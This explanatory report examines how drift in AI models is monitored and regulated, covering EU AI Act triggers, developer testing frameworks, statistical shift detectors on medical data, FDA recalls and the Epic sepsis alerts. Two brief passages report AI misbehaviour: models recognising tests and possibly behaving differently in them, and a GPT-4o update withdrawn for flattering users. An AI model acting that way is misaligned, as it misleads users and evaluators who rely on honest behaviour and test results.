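On the narrow reading, drift falls mainly under Article 72, on post-market monitoring. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, as in Schnurr's hospital. Under Recital 155, monitoring is key to addressing the risks of systems that keep learning after sale.

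Article 72 doesn't set a threshold, a statistical test or an interval between checks. Unlike the EU's medical device rules, it doesn't require providers to choose their own thresholds either. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers have to comply.

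Article 73 has a clearer trigger, a serious incident. The provider must report the incident to the national authority, investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could make the causes harder to establish. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as the law firm Freshfields describes it, the provider's duties pass to the deployer (the organisation using the system) if the provider can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours.

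Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, since other rules cover injuries. But discrimination can be much harder to notice than an injury. Suppose a hiring model used to shortlist 30% of both qualified women and qualified men, and now shortlists only 15% of the women. No rejected applicant can see this from her own case, so someone has to compare the results for many applicants before there is an incident to report.

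### Why general-purpose models lack a reference distribution

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single intended use, so its test data can't serve as a reference set the way a pneumonia model's X-rays can. Developers test language models on exam questions, programming tasks and attempts to provoke harmful answers. These prompts aren't a random sample of what users ask, so a two-sample test would probably find a difference between them and real conversations on the first day of deployment.

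Developers could instead compare this month's conversations with last month's. That would detect a change in use, but it wouldn't show whether the original evaluation covered the new uses. Schnurr identifies a similar problem in the law. The rule on substantial modification compares a system with the one the provider assessed, and general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to use as a baseline.

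The Act has a separate trigger for when someone repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the underlying model. The trigger works less well when use changes gradually. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff start by summarising CVs with it, and some go on to compare candidates systematically. It is unclear when the company has changed the system's purpose, and there may be no specific date when anyone decided to change it.

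### Triggers in the EU Code of Practice

The Act has additional rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter comes from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

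The chapter provides for two levels of re-evaluation. The first is light tests, often automated, run at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. The trigger points can be based on time, computing power used in training, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or which tools it can use. A developer might run a short set of hacking tests every three months and whenever it gives a model a new tool.

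The second is a full risk assessment. A developer must do one before release, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. The *Code* gives these examples of such grounds:

- a condition has occurred that the developer had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its argument
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through further training or new tools
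- people use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the earlier tests were inaccurate

The first ground works much like a safety performance indicator in UL 4600. Under the fourth, a company may have to reassess its model after an accident with a competitor's. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time".

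For its most capable models, a developer must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months and review its whole safety framework at least once a year. It can skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last one.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are similar to those in Article 73. They run from the day the company learns of the incident or, under the *Code*, of its model's involvement in it.

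| Incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (*Code of Practice*) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
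| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

### Developers' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks that describe when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They revise these frameworks often. The early versions used numerical triggers based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Later versions rely more on judgement.

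| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (December 2023) | Every frontier model before external release, unexpectedly capable updates, and significant changes in how the company offers a model (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (October 2024) | A risk report every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable model (February 2026) |
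| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | Regular early-warning tests with alert thresholds (2025) |

Triggers based on compute are easy to check, and models trained with more compute are usually more capable. But a model can also become more capable without further training when people learn to prompt it better or connect it to new tools. Re-evaluating after a set time covers these gains. Google DeepMind leaves a margin for them in its alert thresholds, so that an alert comes before the model could reach a dangerous capability between tests.

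OpenAI's 2025 version also calls for new tests when the company releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, if this makes the earlier report out of date. Both are changes in what the company offers, and the rule has no threshold for changes in usage alone.

### Detecting changes in a hosted model

Many companies use a general-purpose model over the internet and never see its weights, so the supplier can change it without their noticing. The FDA raised this problem when it asked about third-party updates. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but customers can't inspect those versions directly.

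In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical check called model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, then runs a two-sample test on the answers. The test uses MMD, with a kernel that compares two answers letter by letter:

k((x,y), (x′,y′)) = 1{x = x′} · Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i},

where x and x′ are prompts and y and y′ are answers. The kernel is zero for different prompts. For the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both answers have the same character, so two 100-character answers that agree in 80 places score 80. The customer needs several answers to each prompt because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

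With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, including compressed versions of the models. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

For a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy but can save a set of answers on the day of its own evaluation and use them as the reference. The customer can also track the probabilities that some services report for each token (a word or part of one). Timothée Chauvin and colleagues showed in 2025 that averaging these probabilities over requests for a single token can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. They put the cost at about a thousandth of that of earlier methods.

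Such sensitive tests also react to harmless changes, so a customer might treat an alarm only as a reason to repeat its own, more expensive performance tests. The check can also miss a real change because, as Schnurr notes, suppliers often try out new versions on randomly selected users. If a supplier gives the new version to 5% of accounts, a customer that checks from a single account has a 95% chance of seeing only the old one.

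### Comparing test prompts with real use

Checking that a model is unchanged doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble what people ask. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured one aspect of this by asking language models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. Their experiment is in effect a classifier two-sample test, and it shows that many tests look noticeably different from real use. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

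In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to reduce this difference. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the final answer, and had a new model write its own answer. Graders can then look for problems in situations that real users created. However, the conversations come from users of the previous model, and people may ask for different things once the new one is available.

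A developer can also look for uses that its tests leave out. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group them by topic, so analysts can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. If 8% of conversations concern medication and none of the test prompts do, the developer can add prompts about medication. This method needs no fixed reference distribution, because the developer compares each month's use with its current tests.

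### What schedules and capability tests can miss

The case for re-evaluating general-purpose models on a schedule, or when they become more capable, is strongest for the most severe misuse. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the risk depends on the most dangerous user, who has almost no effect on a monthly average over millions of ordinary conversations. A capability test measures what the model could do for such a user. It needs no data about real users, and a regulator can check whether the developer ran it on time.

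For more ordinary harms, the mix of uses matters a great deal. Suppose w_k is the share of conversations devoted to use k, and r_k is the model's rate of serious errors in that use. The overall error rate is

R = Σ_k w_k r_k.

A model might make serious errors in 1% of conversations about programming, 2% of those about schoolwork and 10% of those about personal crises. If these topics make up 60%, 39% and 1% of its conversations, the overall error rate is about 1.5%. If the share about crises grows to 20% while programming falls to 41%, the overall rate rises to about 3.2%. Repeating the original tests would still give the same error rate for each topic, and a capability trigger wouldn't fire.

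The way people use a model can change quickly. A study of ChatGPT by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had tested the update before release, but it had no dedicated test for this behaviour. It later wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its work. The update triggered testing at the right time, but the tests reflected an older pattern of use.

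The *Code of Practice* lists a material change in use as a ground for a new assessment, but it doesn't define "material", and the developer has to notice the change first. The exemption from six-monthly reports can apply to an unchanged model even if its users have changed completely, so the developer loses one chance to notice. A stricter rule could require developers to file a breakdown of uses with each report, and to run new tests whenever a use without its own tests accounts for more than 5% of conversations.

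Developers could apply such a rule fairly easily to their own chatbots, but it would be harder to apply to models that other companies build into their products. As Schnurr points out, a supplier may know little about how even a few business customers use its system, so those customers would have to report changes in use.

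## Whether a detected shift means a worse model

A company that tells its AI supplier about a new use is reporting a shift in the model's inputs. The supplier could retest the model after any detected shift, which makes sense if harmful shifts are nearly always detected, or wait until performance drops, which makes more sense if most detected shifts are harmless. Researchers have measured both rates, mainly on medical data. Some studied natural shifts, such as a move to another hospital, and others simulated shifts by altering images or choosing an unusual mix of patients.

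### Detection rates on three harmful shifts

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M, their monitor based on disagreement between classifiers, with seven other methods on three natural shifts. The first model was trained to predict heart disease from the records of patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second was trained to classify photographs in CIFAR-10, then tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that its makers matched to the original as closely as they could. The third was trained to detect cancer in lymph-node slides from the Camelyon17 collection, then tested on slides from a hospital that stains and scans them differently.

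Each method had a nominal false alarm rate of 10% and ran on batches of 10, 20 or 50 unlabelled cases. The table gives the percentage of batches that set off an alarm for each batch size, in that order.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 / 36 / 66 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 |
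| Uncertainty of several separately trained networks | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 / 12 / 27 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 |
| H-divergence (compares fitted densities) | 15 / 26 / 37 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

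An alarm that went off at random 10% of the time would detect about 10% of the batches in any dataset. With 50 cases, relative Mahalanobis distance, a latent density test, detected 89% of the Camelyon17 batches but only 4% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, which is no better than chance. The new Camelyon17 slides look different from the old ones, while the new CIFAR-10.1 photographs look much the same as the old ones. Only three methods detected most of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, and all three measure how uncertain classifiers are or how much they disagree. The five methods that compare distributions of inputs, representations or predictions detected at most 12%.

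Whether those five methods failed depends on how large a drop in performance the user will tolerate. Nguyen and colleagues count the shift to CIFAR-10.1 as harmful, but note that many models do only slightly worse on it. A user who accepts a loss of five percentage points might prefer no alarm.

D3M's results varied a lot between training runs, and a hospital would install only one run. With batches of 50 heart patients, D3M detected the shift in 69% of batches on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. The averages exclude runs whose false alarm rate exceeded 10% on fresh data from the original source, and a hospital could apply the same check. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rate on these shifts, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Detection improved with larger batches, reaching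 at least 99% on all three datasets with 200 cases per batch.

All three shifts count as harmful, so the table doesn't show how often the methods raise alarms for harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on older admissions and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The natural shift in the data over that period did little or no harm, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

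They also simulated a harmful shift. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and mixed in growing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance dropped sharply and every method detected the shift. But a hospital could have noticed this change from dates of birth alone. The hospital data don't include the harder case, a subtle shift that does a lot of harm.

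### Alarms about shifts that did little harm

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 real photographs of the retina to simulate shifts. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, then created new populations, each containing only one group of patients or images. Their best detector was a classifier two-sample test with a false alarm rate of about 5%. It learned from some images of each population, then compared 500 further images from each.

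The table combines their detection results with the network's performance in each group. Accuracy and sensitivity are for finding disease serious enough to refer.

| New population | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Detection rate | Training images from each population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no shift) | 0.94 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Only women | 0.94 | 0.66 | 79% | 30,000 |
| Only Latin American patients | 0.94 | 0.66 | Almost 100% | 2,000 |
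| Only White patients | 0.95 | 0.54 | 100% | 100 |
| Only patients with other eye diseases too | 0.90 | 0.82 | 100% | 500 |
| Only images of the lowest usable quality | 0.92 | 0.66 | 100% | 500 |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, none of these shifts is harmful when measured by accuracy, and only the shift to White patients is harmful when measured by sensitivity. The test could still detect all of them. It needed the fewest images to detect the one harmful shift, probably because White patients made up only 11% of the original population rather than because the shift was harmful. Koch and colleagues found that shifts towards small groups were easier to detect.

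The shift to patients with other eye diseases lowered accuracy by four points and raised sensitivity by 16. A clinic that worries about missed disease would call this an improvement, while one that is short of specialists might object to the extra referrals. A test on the images can't determine whether the model is worse, because that depends on which mistakes matter more.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift needn't lead to poor performance and call this an important limitation. They want an alarm to start an investigation, and corrective action to follow only if the investigation shows it is needed. One of their experiments also shows a case where monitoring the inputs is necessary. They gave the detector images that experts had judged too poor to interpret, and about 150 images from each population were enough for reliable detection. Nobody could measure the network's accuracy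 on these images, so monitoring accuracy could not have revealed the shift.

A natural shift gave a similar result, though it is harder to interpret. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from another, using an MMD test on image embeddings and the model's outputs. The test detected the arrival of Covid-19 after some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

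The average AUC could have hidden real harm, so this wasn't necessarily a false alarm. Covid-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC didn't measure whether the model handled the new disease sensibly. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such labels less accurate too. When they simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

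Other simulations by Kore and colleagues show that an alarm is little guide to the size of a change. With 4,000 X-rays in each set, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. With only 500 X-rays in each set, the test never detected an increase in male patients, even one of 50%.

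Kore and colleagues nevertheless recommend drift alarms as a trigger for re-evaluation, because a hospital can use them to decide when to pay for labels. An alarm can also show that the hospital is labelling a sample that no longer matches its patients. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women a month because its patients were once 90% men. It measures an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still gives 9%. A hospital that relies on such a sample needs another way to detect that its patients have changed.

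### One hospital's slides and two models

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a case where the larger shift did no harm. Their model classifies a slide as tumour or normal by comparing it with a written description of each. Their reference data came from three Camelyon17 hospitals that use the same type of scanner. The other two hospitals, with Hamamatsu and Philips scanners, served as new sites with natural shifts. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site and compared each batch's distance from the reference with that of an ordinary batch of reference images.

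| | Hamamatsu site | Philips site |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to an ordinary batch | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Anyone who ranked the two sites by distance would have investigated the wrong one first. MMD was about 25 times its usual value at both sites, so it didn't distinguish them either.

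The Philips hospital also supplied the harmful Camelyon17 shift in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. The same slides therefore count as harmful for one model but did no harm to another. A test that receives only the slides gives the same result in both cases, so no threshold could make it right about both models.

The model's confidence did move in the same direction as its performance. Guan and Zhou measure confidence as the average of

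2·|p − 0.5|,

where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.8, and a hesitant 0.55 scores 0.1. At the Hamamatsu site, many predictions moved towards 0.5 and the model confused tumours with normal tissue.

This is weak evidence that confidence works as a general measure. The 20 batches from each site share a scanner and a staining method, so the study has two independent observations, not 40. Random guesses would have got the direction right for both sites a quarter of the time. Every batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images. In a real laboratory the share of tumours varies, and that alone could change the average confidence. A model can also be highly confident in wrong answers.

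### Changes that leave every answer the same

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an alarm might mean. The data may have changed in a way a test can detect, the change may affect what the classifier uses, or the change may worsen a particular measure of performance.

To separate these, they constructed changes that could not affect the model at all. The last layer of a chest X-ray classifier turns a latent representation h into scores z by the formula

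z = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed. In their classifiers, h has 1,024 numbers and z has only 18. There are therefore many directions δ in which Wδ = 0, and moving the representation in such a direction changes nothing, because

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + Wδ + b = Wh + b.

They applied three such changes of different sizes to each of two public classifiers. An MMD test on the representations detected a shift in all six cases, and the same test on five of the scores detected none. The representations had in fact changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

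They then simulated 30 kinds of shift by altering real X-rays, for example by adding noise, rotating the image or covering its centre. Each test compared 200 altered X-rays with 200 reference ones. The test on representations detected 97% of the changes and the test on scores detected 52%. Both gave false alarms on 3% to 7% of unaltered batches.

Badea and colleagues tested which signals predict harm, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). They fitted a simple formula to one classifier and nine of the ten types of alteration, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth type to the other classifier. The average change in the predicted probabilities worked best, with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm. The two measures based on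 representations had errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, so they were no better than that guess, even though the tests that used them detected almost every alteration.

The order of the measures reversed for AUC. The best representation measure predicted the loss of AUC with 43% less error than guessing the average loss, while the change in average probability had 63% more error than that guess. This is probably because AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases. If every probability rises by the same amount, the Brier score can get much worse while the AUC stays the same. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of loss it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

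The AUC comparison was exploratory, and the two classifiers reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. Two other networks that met this minimum showed a similar gap, with 95% of alterations detected from representations and 60% from scores. Changes that could not affect the scores again set off only the alarm on representations.

### Lost performance that sets off no alarm

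Monitoring representations can also miss changes that affect the answers. In another experiment, Badea and colleagues shifted all five scores by a fixed amount, which makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. In the two further networks, the test on scores detected the four larger shifts and the test on representations detected none. In the original classifiers, the test on representations detected five of six shifts, while the test on scores detected three. The harm in those classifiers was tiny, at most 0.00135 on a Brier score of about 0.056, so this experiment doesn't show that representation tests miss serious damage.

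Neither test can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and a monitor with few labels may also miss it. *Available Guardrails* simulates such a shift for a model that identifies what a user's request is about, by turning some of the model's confident, correct answers into wrong ones. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It caught a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

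A monitor that labels 5% of 2,000 requests has 100 labels. If 2.5% of answers have become wrong, those labels contain two or three extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. Because the monitor makes many checks, it also needs a stricter threshold for each one.

With a tolerance of five percentage points, this shift would be benign, and it would be correct not to raise an alarm. But the simulated system guaranteed that 90% of its answers would be right, which left little room for extra mistakes. After a 5% shift, it could meet that guarantee only by collecting new labels and answering about half of all requests. After a 10% shift, it could no longer certify any answers. Evidence of lost performance can therefore come too late, especially when few labels are available.

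### Requiring drift and lost performance together

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* tries to combine the two signals. It uses 1.35 million real loans from 2007 to 2018, so the drift is natural, and the model predicts which borrowers will default. At the end of each year from 2010, the policy calculates a drift score,

D = 0.5·KS + 0.5·JSD,

where KS is the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over numerical features such as income, and JSD is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a comparable measure for categories such as the borrower's state. It then follows this rule:

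| Drift score | Performance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | Predicted probabilities accurate enough | None |
| Moderate | Predicted probabilities too inaccurate | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| Severe | Acceptable | Retrain |
| Severe | Probabilities or ranking too poor | Retrain and recalibrate |

In the study, retraining counts as five units of cost and recalibration as one. Retraining every year used 45 units and gave an average AUC of 0.661. The rule retrained once and recalibrated twice, for a total of 12 units that seems to include the initial training, and its average AUC was 0.641. Without any updates, the average was 0.608. The rule kept more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining with about a quarter of the units.

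Performance also varied slightly less from year to year under the rule than under yearly retraining, but with only nine years of data the confidence intervals overlap widely. The thresholds came from a search over 69 combinations on those same nine years of data, which a bank choosing thresholds in 2010 would not have had. The policy also assumes that each year's outcomes are known before the next year's decision, but many borrowers who take out a loan in December and eventually default are still paying in January.

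The rule requires both signals only when drift is moderate. Severe drift triggers retraining even if the model still works well, and low drift triggers no action even if the bank's own records show that the model is failing. The rule would therefore trigger no action in the recession described earlier, where the applicants look the same but twice as many default. A bank that adopted the rule would do better to add an action for when performance falls without drift.

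The study also doesn't include a policy based on performance alone. The savings may come entirely from not retraining every year, in which case measuring drift would have added nothing.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

On the evidence so far, an input alarm is a good reason to label some recent cases but a poor reason to withdraw or retrain a model. Shifts that did little or no measured harm set off alarms on retinal images, chest X-rays and pathology slides, and the size of a shift was a poor guide to harm. Input alarms are also not enough on their own, because nearly all the tests that compare distributions missed the shift in CIFAR-10.1, and none could detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. To find the failures these tests miss, a hospital has to label a random sample of cases even when there has been no alarm.

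None of these studies can show what share of alarms in ordinary use would indicate a worse model. Researchers running a simulation know exactly what changed and can repeat it hundreds of times, so they can measure a detection rate precisely. But they also choose the shifts, and if Badea and colleagues had included more severe alterations among their 30, a larger share of the alarms would have indicated harm. Their changes to the representation show that an alarm can go off without any harm, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

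Natural shifts are better evidence on that point, but the studies that measured performance through them cover only one pandemic in one hospital system, two new pathology sites, a few years at seven hospitals and nine years of loans. Thousands of images from one new scanner make the estimate for that scanner more precise, but they are still one shift.

A better study would follow many hospitals for several years and count shifts instead of images. The researchers would fix the performance measure and the tolerance in advance and run several monitors side by side. Experts would label a random sample every quarter, whether or not there had been an alarm. Labelling only after alarms would show how many alarms were unnecessary but would miss harmful shifts that triggered none. The experts would have to work from the original images, because software that reads reports can be affected by the same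 shift as the model.

Such a study would have to be large. With 400 labelled cases, a hospital can measure an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, so it could not be sure whether a shift close to the tolerance was harmful. If the study found 20 clearly harmful shifts and a monitor detected 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate would run from 56% to 94%. If the monitor detected 80 out of 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

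If input monitors detected nearly all harmful shifts, hospitals could save most of their labelling budget for the weeks after an alarm. If the monitors missed a third, hospitals would also need to label random cases regularly, and the main benefit of an input alarm would be an earlier warning. The hospitals that ECRI is recruiting for its work with the FDA could measure what share of harmful shifts the monitors detect, if they agreed to label cases in months without an alarm too.

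## How reliably regulatory triggers have fired

The evidence on regulatory triggers comes from official records of recalls and adverse events, and from a few failures with known dates. Researchers can test a statistical monitor by simulating hundreds of shifts and counting how many it detects, but they can't test a regulatory trigger this way, because it depends on real accidents and on people deciding to report them.

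### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times. The search found 182 recall events, but each pairing of a recall number with a device counts as an event, so one fault can appear several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for 44. Most of the others involved physical or biochemical hazards. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

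The categories don't show how many recalls followed a shift in the data, because a diagnostic error could come from a new group of patients or from a programming mistake present from the start. The timing suggests that many faults were there early. About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is partly because many of the devices were new, and a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But Lee and colleagues' survival estimates account for this and also show a falling risk. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and another 1.7% in the two years after that. If gradual drift caused most recalls, the risk would probably rise as patients and equipment became less like those in the test data.

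*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days on the market. Nobody knows when each fault began, so this figure doesn't measure how long the faults took to detect. For example, if a company gets clearance in January, releases a faulty update in November and recalls the device in December, the time to recall is eleven months, but the fault took only one month to detect.

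The share of devices recalled doesn't show how often manufacturers catch serious faults either, because the number of devices with such faults is unknown. The 60 recalled devices would be all the faulty ones if only 60 of Lee and colleagues' 950 devices had serious faults, but one in five if 300 did. The count also leaves out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so it would miss a failing model that a company quietly fixed.

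Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices. Ren, Fraser and Caiani found a difference in the same direction, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that there was none. Such devices are common. Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that suspects a device's performance has declined may therefore have no good earlier figure to compare with its own.

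Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Alternatively, their devices may have more users who might notice a fault.

A problem can also continue after a recall. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

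### What adverse event reports leave out

Injury and malfunction reports should reveal some problems before a recall. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. The reports covered 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to 82%.

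A product may have more reports than another because its manufacturer reports more diligently or because more people use it, even if it is no worse. MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used, so nobody can calculate reports per use from it. If reports about a device rise from 10 to 20 a year while its use triples, reports per use fall by a third. A small number of reports can also hide a serious problem. One monitoring platform had only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

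The reports also lack the details needed to link a failure to a shift in the data. All 943 omit the location of the event, so an analyst couldn't tell if ten of them came from a hospital that had just bought a new scanner. About a third omit the date, so no one can calculate how long the problem lasted before someone reported it.

Some of the reports were false alarms. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and in both the family told the manufacturer that the device wasn't involved or gave no sign that it was. An injury report about software that analyses heart scans was actually about a human analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues didn't estimate how common such false alarms are, and they note that nobody independently investigates the reports before they enter the database.

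The larger problem is that each report describes a single case, while drift usually becomes visible only across many. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model could still be accurate, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, the model is badly wrong, but nobody could tell that from a single patient's record. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system offers no way to report a covariate or concept shift. A fall below the labelled sensitivity could still count as a malfunction, but somebody would have to add up the cases to detect it.

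Clinicians may also have no reason to report a poor model. If a triage tool stops being useful, they can ignore it, and the manufacturer may never learn of the problem. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report substantial changes in training data or conditions of use every three months. This would put some shifts on record before they hurt anyone, but manufacturers can only report the changes they know about.

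### The sepsis model during COVID-19

Hospital staff can respond to a failing model without any regulatory trigger. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns clinicians that a patient may have sepsis, since 2017. The model did not need FDA review before use, and nobody had to report its failures to a central body.

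*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. It compared the week three weeks before each hospital's first case with the week three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

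Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's own AI committee made the decision. They call the alerts spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

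Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so they can't confirm from their figures that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could raise the share of patients who triggered alerts even if the model worked as before. The pause still made sense if nurses were spending their time on alerts that didn't help.

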